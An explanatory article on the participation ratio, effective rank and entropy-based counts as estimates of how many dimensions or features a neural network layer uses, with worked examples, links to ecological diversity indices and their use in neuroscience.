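# Participation ratio, effective rank and entropy estimates of how many features a network represents

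## Features, dimensions and the problem of counting them

The participation ratio, the effective rank and the exponentiated entropy of a sparse dictionary each reduce the activity of a neural network layer to a single number. Researchers interpret that number as a count of the dimensions the layer uses or of the features it represents. These are different quantities, and a layer can have many more features than dimensions.

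A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. For a given input, every neuron in a layer outputs one number. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector, and the number of neurons, $N$, is the layer's width. A layer of width 512 therefore turns each input (in a language model, each word or piece of a word) into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Many inputs produce a cloud of points, which is the starting point for all three formulas.

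### Covariance, eigenvalues and rank

With two neurons the cloud fits on paper. Plot the first neuron's activation along the horizontal axis and the second's along the vertical. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, the cloud has no preferred direction. If they tend to rise and fall together, it stretches along the diagonal. The activation covariance records this stretching. Writing $x$ for the activation vector and $\mu$ for its average over inputs,

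$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\right].$$

The covariance matrix $C$ is an $N \times N$ table whose diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons and whose other entries measure how much each pair of neurons varies together. The variance of the neurons' activity along any unit vector $u$ is $u^\top C u$.

Suppose that both neurons have variance 2 and that their covariance is 1. The variance is then largest along the rising diagonal, where it is 3, and smallest along the falling one, where it is 1. These diagonals are the principal directions of the cloud, the variances 3 and 1 are the eigenvalues of $C$, and the full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum of $C$. The eigenvalues add up to 4, the total variance of the two neurons. Rotating the axes would change the variance along each axis but not the eigenvalues, so the spectrum describes the cloud itself.

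If the second neuron copies the first exactly, every point falls on one line and the eigenvalues become 4 and 0. The rank of $C$ is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, here 1. It gives the number of dimensions in which the cloud has any extent, and it cannot exceed the width.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the layer encodes, for instance that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from the assumption that each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a weighted sum,

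$$x = \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength on the present input, zero if the feature is absent. The assumption has evidence behind it, such as the old finding that the vectors for "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" obey a rough arithmetic. It also has exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, list quantities that language models encode along curves and concepts that span several dimensions. Nor is there an agreed definition of a feature: Elhage and colleagues weighed three and did not commit themselves fully to any. Every count of features inherits some of that looseness.

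A layer of width $N$ can hold at most $N$ feature directions that are all perpendicular to one another. When the directions are perpendicular, projecting the activation vector onto one of them gives the strength of that feature exactly. The directions need not line up with the neurons. If two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish neurons that respond to several features from superposition, in which the layer stores more than $N$ features and their directions therefore overlap.

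Overlap has a price. Projecting onto $w_i$, with all directions of length 1, now gives

$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j .$$

The sum on the right is interference, the error in reading feature $i$ caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own. Inactive features contribute nothing, so the sum has few nonzero terms when few features are active at once. Each term can also be small in a wide layer, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

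The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The first feature adds 1 to the neuron's activation when it is on and the second subtracts 1, so the activation is $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is on independently with probability $p$. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, can recover the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ that is one input in ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues show that a purely linear readout of the same neuron accounts for at most half of that variance, however rare the features are.

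### The toy model and the sparse autoencoder

Whether training actually produces such arrangements is an empirical matter, and Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out. Its inputs are lists of $M$ artificial features, each equal to zero with some fixed probability and otherwise drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $N$ neurons, with $N$ smaller than $M$, and a ReLU readout tries to restore it:

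$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize the squared difference between $f$ and $f'$, with more weight on features that the experimenters rate as more important. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$.

A model with two neurons, trained on five features of unequal importance, stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three when most features are active in each input. As the features become sparser, the model stores more of them, in directions that are not all orthogonal. Storing extra features this way never helps without the ReLU. With the ReLU, negative interference does no harm when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well.

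Features in the toy model are easy to count because the matrix $W$ is known. Each feature has a column in $W$ whose length is near 1 if the model stores the feature and near 0 if it drops it, so Elhage and colleagues add up the squared lengths. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies a participation ratio to the column lengths in the same model. Once that count exceeds the model's width, some of the feature directions must overlap. For a trained language model, $W$ is not known, so researchers have to estimate the directions from activations.

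The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that learns to rebuild recorded activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. In its standard form it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the directions of the active latents plus a constant. The number of latents, the dictionary size, is the researcher's choice and usually exceeds the width. Training minimises

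$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total latent activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any one input. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fix the length of the latent directions. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

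A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate depends on the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons. In the smallest dictionary, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three that did so, one responding mainly to digits and another mainly to letters, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more. They concede that, on some accounts of superposition, asking for the "correct number of features" may not be well posed.

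### Why rank and the number of active latents fail

The rank of the activation covariance and the number of latents in a trained sparse autoencoder that ever activate are both easy to obtain, but neither count is very useful.

In the earlier example of a neuron that copies its neighbour, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0 and the rank is 1. Adding independent noise of variance one millionth to the copy raises the smaller eigenvalue to about half a millionth. The rank rises to 2, although the cloud looks the same on any plot. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call the rank ill-posed for this reason. Measured activations nearly always have a little variance in every direction, so their rank tends to equal the layer's width whatever the layer is doing.

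The common fix is to ignore eigenvalues below a threshold, but the count then depends on the threshold. For the spectrum 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, a cut at 0.05 leaves two dimensions and a cut at 0.005 leaves three. Nothing in the data favours either cut, because a steadily shrinking spectrum has no gap. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix whose singular values (which are the eigenvalues for a covariance matrix) halve at each step. It has full rank at any size, yet the sum of the squared singular values never exceeds four thirds of the largest square, so nearly all of that sum comes from the first few directions. Effective rank avoids jumps in the count because it varies continuously with the entries of the matrix, as *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) notes.

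Counting active latents has a similar problem, because a latent that fires once adds as much to the total as one that fires constantly. In one of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, the latents fall into two main groups, one active on roughly one token in a hundred thousand and the other on roughly one in ten million. Almost none of the rarer latents had a discernible meaning, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that they are a by-product of training the autoencoder. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda describes a replication on another small model in which more than half of the latents were very rare and nearly all of these detected the same direction. In a large enough dictionary, a plain count would include that one direction thousands of times.

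The count of active latents also depends on the sample size, and it can keep rising as the sample grows even though the network hasn't changed. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million, but it will almost certainly appear in a sample of a hundred million.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that rare features should count for less than common ones. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents activate at some point, but their entropy-based count, which discounts latents that activate rarely or weakly, is 5,600. How steep the discount should be depends on what the count is for. Someone searching a model for one rare and dangerous behaviour might want no discount at all. The participation ratio, the effective rank and the entropy-based count all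 belong to a family of measures called effective numbers, in which the steepness of the discount is an explicit setting.

### Five features in two dimensions

A small example lets readers compare the counts by hand. Elhage and colleagues trained a two-neuron version of their toy model on five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and the five feature directions formed a regular pentagon. The example here uses the same pentagon but simplifies the rest. Five features, A to E, have directions of length 1 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Each input activates exactly one feature, always with strength 1, and each feature is active on a fifth of the inputs. The activation vector is therefore always one of five evenly spaced points on a circle.

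Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and all other pairs have one of −0.81. The squares of these inner products, added over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, come to 7.5, which Shi and colleagues show is the smallest possible total for five unit directions in a plane. The table gives the projection of the activation vector onto each direction, first for an input that the example allows and then for one that it rules out.

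| Direction | Only A active | A and C both active |
|---|---|---|
| A (0°) | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B (72°) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C (144°) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D (216°) | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E (288°) | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The features can be recovered by subtracting 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees, rounded) from every projection, setting negative values to zero, and dividing by the 0.69 that remains for the active feature. In the first column, this returns 1 for A and 0 for the rest. By symmetry, the same holds for the other four features, so two neurons can represent five features without error when only one is active at a time. In the second column, where A and C are active, the procedure returns zero for both and a positive value for B, which is inactive.

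This layer could be said to represent two features, because two numbers specify every activation vector, or five, because a simple readout recovers five different properties of the input from those two numbers.

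## The effective number of unequal shares

The five features of the pentagon are easy to count because each accounts for a fifth of the activity. If feature A accounted for 96% and the other four for 1% each, a count of five would be a poor summary. An effective number is the number of equal shares that would be as spread out as the unequal shares in a list. The participation ratio, the effective rank and the entropy-based count differ in the list they start from and in how they measure spread.

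### The formula at each order

Dividing every entry of a list of nonnegative numbers by their total turns the list into shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that sum to 1. The ecologist Mark Hill published the general formula for their effective number in 1973:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where the sum runs over the nonzero shares and $q$ is the order. For $n$ equal shares the sum is $n \cdot n^{-q} = n^{1-q}$, and the outer exponent turns this into $n$. An unequal list therefore has the same sum as a list of $D_q$ equal shares. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, presents the calculation as a recipe for ecologists: work out a diversity index for $D$ equally common species, set it equal to the index of the real community, and solve for $D$. Indices that look quite different on paper give the same $D$ if they depend on the shares only through the same sum.

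At order 0, every nonzero share contributes 1, so $D_0$ is the number of nonzero shares. For eigenvalues this is the rank, and for latents it is the number that ever activate.

At order 2 the formula becomes

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where the $a_i$ are the original numbers before division by their total. The sum of squared shares is the probability that two independent random draws produce the same item, if each item's chance of coming up equals its share. $D_2$ is the average number of such pairs one has to draw before getting a match.

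Order 1 needs a limit, because at $q = 1$ the sum is 1 and the outer exponent is infinite. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln D_q = \frac{\ln \sum_i p_i^{\,q}}{1-q}.$$

Both the numerator and the denominator go to zero as $q$ approaches 1, so by l'Hôpital's rule the limit is the ratio of their derivatives. The derivative of the numerator tends to $\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ and that of the denominator is $-1$. Hence

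$$D_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The quantity in the exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares, a measure of how uncertain the result of one random draw is.

As the order grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum and $D_q$ approaches $1/\max_i p_i$.

For the shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the effective number at order 0 is 4. For order 1, we average the base-2 logarithms of $1/p_i$, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3, weighting each by its share. The average is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75, so the effective number is $2^{1.75}$, or 3.36. (Any base gives the same answer if the exponential uses it too.) For order 2, the squared shares add up to 0.34375, so the effective number is the reciprocal, 2.91. At infinite order, it is 2.

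### Why the count never rises with the order

The order of these results holds for every list. The logarithm curves downward, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. With the shares themselves as weights, this gives

$$\ln D_0 = \ln \sum_i p_i \cdot \frac{1}{p_i} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{1}{p_i} = \ln D_1,$$

$$\ln D_1 = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \;\ge\; -\ln \sum_i p_i \cdot p_i = \ln D_2 .$$

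The effective number of order 2 never exceeds that of order 1, which never exceeds that of order 0. All three are equal only when the nonzero shares are equal. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains this pattern through rarity, defined as $1/p_i$. The effective numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 are the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the rarities, each weighted by the shares. The arithmetic mean is never less than the geometric mean, which is never less than the harmonic mean.

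For orders in between, one can differentiate with respect to $q$. With new weights $w_i = p_i^{\,q} / \sum_j p_j^{\,q}$, the result is

$$\frac{d}{dq} \ln D_q = -\frac{1}{(1-q)^2} \sum_i w_i \ln \frac{w_i}{p_i}.$$

The sum on the right cannot be negative, because it is the negative of $\sum_i w_i \ln (p_i/w_i)$, which is at most $\ln \sum_i p_i = 0$ by the same property of the logarithm. The derivative is therefore at most zero. Since $D_q$ is also continuous at $q = 1$, the effective number never increases with the order.

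For $q \ge 0$, $D_q$ is therefore at most $D_0$, which is at most $n$, the length of the list. It is at least $1/\max_i p_i$, which is at least 1. The upper bound fails for negative orders, where small shares count for more than large ones. At order minus infinity, the four-entry list worked above has an effective number of 8. Leinster gives this as the reason ecologists generally avoid negative orders.

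The gap between orders can be large, and it can reverse a comparison.

| Shares | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 4 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Four of 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One of 0.7, thirty of 0.01 | 31 | 5.11 | 2.03 |

The list with one dominant share is more spread out than four equal shares at order 1 and less spread out at order 2. Lengthening its tail widens the gap between its order-1 and order-2 numbers. If the remaining 0.3 were split into 3,000 equal shares, the order-1 number would rise to about 20. The order-2 number would stay below $1/0.7^2$, or about 2.04, however long the tail. Such reversals are also common in real data. Leinster cites a survey of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, in which the ranking of at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites reverses as the order varies.

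Jost prefers order 1 and considers it neutral, because orders below 1 give rare items more weight than their frequency warrants and orders above 1 give them less. In *Measuring diversity*, a lecture on the same family, Leinster recommends using all the orders, partly because a researcher free to pick one might pick the one with the most welcome result. The two positions are compatible. Weighting items by frequency is a good default when nothing else is known about their importance, but the order-1 number alone does not show whether one share dominates the list.

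This last point mattered in a recent dispute over whether language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Among 617 responses that used a single metaphor, the order-1 effective number of comparisons was 1.86, close to what two clusters of similar size would give. But 85.1% of those responses compared time to a river, and no other comparison was nearly as common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore report the largest share alongside the effective number.

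### Doubling and how finely the items are cut

Splitting every share in half doubles the effective number at every order, whatever the shares are. Each term $p_i^{\,q}$ becomes $2\,(p_i/2)^q = 2^{1-q} p_i^{\,q}$, so the sum grows by a factor of $2^{1-q}$, which the outer exponent turns into 2. For example, splitting the shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 gives eight shares, with effective numbers of 8, 6.73 and 5.82 at orders 0, 1 and 2.

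Jost, who credits this doubling property to Hill, wanted it because ecologists had been reporting raw entropies as if they were amounts of diversity. A community of sixteen equally common species is, in the ordinary sense, twice as diverse as one of eight, yet their entropies are 4 and 3 bits. Leinster repeats an example of Jost's in which an asteroid kills nine tenths of the million equally common species on a continent, and the entropy falls by 17%. When a bird eats one of four equally common insect species in a patch of grass, the entropy falls by 21%. The effective number of species falls by 90% in the first case and 25% in the second. A fall from 90 effective species to 60 lowers the entropy only from 4.5 to 4.1 nats.

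A drawback of this property is that the count depends on how the units are defined. Jost gives the example of reclassifying the males and females of each species as separate species, which doubles the count without changing the animals in the community. Ecologists can usually agree on what a species is, but researchers have no such agreement about features, as the base64 latents showed. If a larger dictionary replaced every latent with two, each with half of the old activation, the effective number of latents would double at every order, even though the network was the same.

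Splitting a single share $p$ into equal halves multiplies the order-1 number by $2^p$. For the list above, halving the largest share raises the number from 3.36 to 4.76, while halving one of the smallest raises it only to 3.67. An uneven split raises the number less at higher orders. If every share splits nine to one, the number doubles at order 0 but grows by 38% at order 1 and 22% at order 2.

One remedy is to account for how similar the items are. Hill's formula treats any two items as entirely different, so a field with ten similar grasses is as diverse as one with ten unrelated plants. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) identifies this as a shortcoming of the formula outside ecology and proposes a family of measures based on similarity, in which a collection of identical items has a diversity of 1. To use this remedy, the researcher has to choose a measure of similarity between features.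 The resulting measures are also outside Hill's family. Leinster proved that the effective numbers of the various orders are the only measures that meet six conditions: the doubling property extends to any number of copies, the order of listing makes no difference, absent items make no difference, small changes in the nonzero shares have small effects, a single item counts as 1, and making one part of a collection more diverse never makes the whole less diverse.

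### Origins in other fields

Several fields arrived at order 2 separately. Simpson's *Measurement of Diversity* (*Nature*, 1949) gave ecologists the sum of squared shares as an index of concentration, and the reciprocal of that sum is $D_2$. Economists use the same sum, taken over firms' market shares, to measure the concentration of an industry, and political scientists have used its reciprocal to compute the effective number of parties in a parliament.

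Physicists use $D_2$ to study vibrations. In some disordered materials, a vibration can stay close to a few atoms instead of spreading through the whole sample. Dividing the squared amplitude at each atom by the total gives a list of shares, and $D_2$ of that list is the number of atoms that take part. R. J. Bell and P. Dean used this measure in 1970 to study the vibrations of glass. They divided it by the number of atoms to get a fraction, which they called the participation ratio. Later authors often keep the name without the division, so readers may need to check which version a paper reports. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) reports a participation ratio of 0.18 for the wiring of 18,028 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, against 0.5 for a random matrix of the same size. Both are fractions, and the undivided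 number for the fly is about 3,200.

The effective number of order 1 is the exponential of the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for the theory of communication. In 1961 Alfréd Rényi generalised this entropy to a family whose exponentials are Hill's numbers. In 1977 Frederick Jelinek and colleagues, who worked on speech recognition, used the exponential of the entropy to measure the difficulty of a recognition task, and called it perplexity. If the next word has a perplexity of 20, it is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, even if the vocabulary contains thousands. Bereska and colleagues cite both perplexity and the ecologists' formula as precedents for their count of features.

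### The same formula on different lists

Specifying any of the remaining measures in this subject requires stating both a list and an order. The name alone is not enough. Clark and colleagues, for instance, use "effective rank" for an order-2 quantity, although the term more often refers to order 1.

The choice of list can matter more than the choice of order. In the pentagon example, the two principal directions have equal variance and the five features have equal shares of the activity, so every order gives 2 for the first list and 5 for the second. Two lists of the same length can also respond differently to the same change. If every neuron in a layer were duplicated exactly, the effective number of neurons, computed from their energies (mean squared activations), would double. The effective number of covariance eigenvalues would stay the same, because the copies add no new directions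 of variation.

The singular values in the table are those of the matrix whose rows are the centred activation vectors, and they are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. The feature norms are the lengths of the columns of $W$ in the toy model. A latent's mass share is its activation summed over inputs, divided by the same sum for all latents.

| Measure | List | Entries in the list | Order |
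|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | Covariance eigenvalues | Width | 2 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue form | Covariance eigenvalues | Width | 1 |
| Effective rank, singular-value form | Singular values of the activations | At most the width | 1 |
| Participation ratio over neurons | Neuron energies | Width | 2 |
| Participation ratio over features | Feature norms | Number of features in the toy model's input | 2 |
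| Effective feature count, $F$ | Mass shares | Dictionary size | 1 |

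## The participation ratio of the activation covariance

The participation ratio is the order-2 effective number of the covariance eigenvalues. For a layer of width $N$ whose activation covariance $C$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The two correlated neurons used earlier, with eigenvalues 3 and 1, have a participation ratio of 16/10, or 1.6. The second direction has a third of the variance of the first and adds 0.6 to the count. When one neuron copies the other exactly, the ratio is 1. The small amount of noise that raised that pair's rank to 2 leaves the ratio at 1 to six decimal places.

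### Equivalent forms

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of $C^2$ are the squares of those of $C$, so the sum of squared eigenvalues is the trace of $C^2$. Because $C$ is symmetric, that trace is simply the sum of the squares of all its entries:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)} = \frac{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}.$$

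For the two neurons, with variances of 2 and a covariance of 1, this gives 16/(4 + 1 + 1 + 4), again 1.6. This calculation doesn't require the eigenvalues. Summing the squared entries takes about $N^2$ operations, while a full eigendecomposition takes on the order of $N^3$. At a width of 4,096, that is about 17 million operations rather than 69 billion. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, using the table of inner products between inputs can save more computation. Clark and colleagues point out, for activity recorded over time, that this table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the neuron-by-neuron table, up to a common scale.

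The trace form also shows directly how correlations between neurons lower the count, since each one adds to the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, work out the case in which all neurons have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The result is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho^2},$$

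which stays below $1/\rho^2$ however many neurons there are. A correlation of 0.1 looks weak, but 4,096 neurons that all share it have a participation ratio of only 98.

A third form uses the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. Let $c$ be their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean $\bar\lambda$. The eigenvalues add up to $N\bar\lambda$ and their squares to $N\bar\lambda^2(1 + c^2)$, so

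$$\text{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + c^2}.$$

The eigenvalues 3 and 1 have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so $c$ is 0.5 and the ratio is 2/1.25. Independent noise of equal strength in every neuron adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which raises the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The coefficient of variation therefore falls, and the participation ratio rises towards the width.

The last form compares pairs of inputs. Let $x$ and $y$ be the activation vectors for two independently drawn inputs, after subtracting the average vector. Averaging $(x \cdot y)^2 = x^\top y\, y^\top x$ over $y$ gives $x^\top C x$, and averaging that over $x$ gives $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$. Hence

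$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[(x \cdot y)^2\right]}.$$

If all the activation vectors have length 1, the participation ratio is the reciprocal of the average squared dot product between the vectors for two random inputs. A layer has a high ratio when its responses to different inputs are close to perpendicular.

### What the ratio counts

In the pentagon example, the average activation vector is zero and every vector has length 1, so the pairwise form applies directly. Two random inputs activate one of 25 equally likely ordered pairs of features. The five pairs of a feature with itself contribute 5 to the total squared overlap, and the other twenty contribute the 7.5 computed earlier. The average squared overlap is 12.5/25, or 0.5, so the participation ratio is 1/0.5, or 2.

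The participation ratio would still be 2 if the layer stored a hundred features at equal angles around the circle. Three or more evenly spaced directions always give the same covariance matrix, with 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The participation ratio is computed from the covariance alone, so here it can't be used to distinguish five features from a hundred, however much data is collected.

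The participation ratio can also be lower than the number of features when there is no superposition. Suppose two independent features lie at right angles, with variances 9 and 1. Projecting the activations onto either feature's direction recovers that feature perfectly, yet the participation ratio is 100/82, or 1.22. The ratio counts directions of comparable variance, and weaker directions count for less than one each.

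The participation ratio also doesn't record how the points lie within those directions. A value close to 2 can come from a cloud that fills a plane or from two separate clouds that each lie along a line, as Mazzucato and colleagues point out. A curve that bends through fifty directions can have a participation ratio near fifty even though one number specifies any point on it. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) therefore call the usual ratio a global dimensionality. They obtain a local dimensionality by computing the ratio from only the points near a chosen point, then averaging over choices of that point.

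### How neuroscience came to use it

Neuroscientists treat the firing rates of $N$ recorded neurons as a point in $N$-dimensional space, like the activations of a layer. In *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009) simulated a network of 1,000 randomly connected neurons. Such a network produces chaotic activity without any input when its connections are strong enough. To measure how many dimensions this activity occupies, they introduced the reciprocal of the sum of squared variance shares, which they called $N_{\text{eff}}$, an effective number of principal components.

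$N_{\text{eff}}$ rose with the connection strength and grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network, but it remained at about 2% of that size even for strong connections, or around 20 dimensions for 1,000 neurons. A strong oscillating input suppressed the chaos and left an orbit close to a circle in a plane. *Inferring Stimulus Selectivity from the Spatial Structure of Neural Network Dynamics* (Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2010) used the same quantity again, and later work on recordings adopted it.

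Experimenters had a more pressing reason to want such a number, because a typical experiment recorded a few hundred neurons at most, while brain areas involved in complex behaviour contain millions or more. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, collected 20 experiments on insects, rodents and macaques and found that a few dimensions captured much of the variance in nearly all of them. In one experiment, 12 dimensions were enough for 993 recorded units. Either the activity was that simple, or the experiments recorded too few neurons to show its complexity.

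Gao and colleagues attribute the limit on dimensionality to the task. If a monkey makes one reach lasting 600 milliseconds, and its pattern of neural activity needs about 100 milliseconds to change appreciably, the pattern can turn in a new direction only a handful of times before the reach ends. The number of dimensions it can explore is at most proportional to the duration divided by this correlation time, and reaching in several directions multiplies the limit by a similar factor for angle. They prove that a quantity of this kind, called the neural task complexity, is an upper bound on the dimensionality. Once the number of recorded neurons is well above the bound, recording more while the animal repeats the same task will not raise the dimensionality. According to an article in The Transmitter, low dimensionality is probably to be expected because laboratory tasks are so constrained.

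In an artificial network, the participation ratio also depends on both the layer and the set of inputs, so a narrow set can give a low value for a layer that would have a much higher one on varied text.

The participation ratio suited this work because it requires no cut-off for how much variance to explain, and because its trace form lets theorists calculate it from variances and correlations alone. Mazzucato and colleagues relied on both advantages.

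### Taste responses in rats

Mazzucato and colleagues recorded from the gustatory cortex, which processes taste, in alert rats. Each rat had a movable bundle of sixteen fine wires in this area and a tube that delivered drops of salt, sucrose, citric acid or quinine solution into its mouth. The researchers compared the five seconds after a taste with five-second periods between trials, without a stimulus. They removed nearly silent neurons and some that probably responded to touch, and kept only groups of at least three neurons recorded together. This left 167 neurons in 27 groups of three to nine.

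The activity vectors came from a statistical model rather than from raw firing rates. The model divided each trial into stretches during which the whole group of neurons fired at roughly constant rates, and each stretch gave one vector. The participation ratio of these vectors averaged 2.6 between trials, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across groups, and 2.0 after a taste, with a standard deviation of 0.6. In one group of eight neurons, it was 4.4 between trials and between 1.3 and 1.7 for the four tastes. Each additional neuron in a group was associated with an increase in the participation ratio of 0.26 between trials and 0.13 after a taste.

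The amount of data could have caused part of this difference, because the researchers had 73 to 129 trials per session for the periods without a stimulus and only 7 to 11 for each taste. But the difference remained when they repeated the comparison with equal numbers and lengths of trials (p < 0.001). They interpret this to mean that a taste sends the activity along a more stereotyped path. A simulated network with clusters of strongly connected neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.9 without a stimulus and 2.4 with one, because the stimulus limited which clusters became active.

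The comparison is more informative than the values themselves. The ratio can't vary much in groups of at most nine neurons, and it also depends on how one builds the activity vectors. When Mazzucato and colleagues used fixed 200-millisecond bins instead of the modelled stretches, the ratio rose about twice as much per neuron. Bins that span a change of state weaken the measured correlations, which raises the ratio.

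### How much variance the leading directions hold

People often take a participation ratio of 20 to mean that the 20 leading directions hold most of the variance. Chun and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues with finding that, when the ratio is N, the N leading directions typically hold 70 to 80% of the variance. In the rat recordings, they held roughly 80 to 90%.

This pattern holds in the spectra people have measured, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. If each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction $r$ of the one before, the participation ratio of a long spectrum is $(1+r)/(1-r)$. For $r$ close to 1, that many leading directions hold about $1 - e^{-2}$, or 86%, of the variance. The share is lower if the spectrum falls more slowly. With 1,000 eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the participation ratio is 34 and the first 34 directions hold 55% of the variance.

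The 4,096 equally correlated neurons are an extreme case. One direction, in which all of them rise and fall together, has 10% of the variance, and the other 4,095 directions share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 98, but the leading 98 directions hold only 12% of the variance. It therefore helps to check the cumulative variance before compressing a layer to as many dimensions as its participation ratio.

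### Why small samples give low values

The covariance in the formula is an average over all possible inputs, and in practice researchers have a finite number $P$ of them. In a brain they also record only $Q$ neurons out of a much larger population. The usual procedure is to compute the covariance from the sample and put it into the formula. Chun and colleagues show that the resulting estimate $\hat\gamma$ is systematically too low. If $\gamma$ is the true value,

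$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

on average. Electrical resistances in parallel combine by the same rule, and there too the smallest term has the most influence on the result.

If the true participation ratio is 50, with 200 inputs and 100 recorded neurons, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the estimate is about 29.

The pairwise form of the participation ratio explains the first term. Suppose for the moment that all neurons are available and that every activation vector has length 1. A true value of 50 means that two different inputs have an average squared overlap of 0.02. A sample of 200 inputs has 40,000 ordered pairs, and the standard calculation averages over all of them, including the 200 pairs in which an input meets itself. Each of those has an overlap of exactly 1. The average becomes

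$$\frac{200 \times 1 + 39{,}800 \times 0.02}{40{,}000} = 0.0249,$$

and the estimate is 40. The self-pairs are only 0.5% of the total, but they supply a fifth of the sum. Sampling the neurons has a matching effect, since an overlap measured on a few neurons is noisy and squaring turns noise of either sign into a positive amount. That lowers the estimate further, from 40 to 29.

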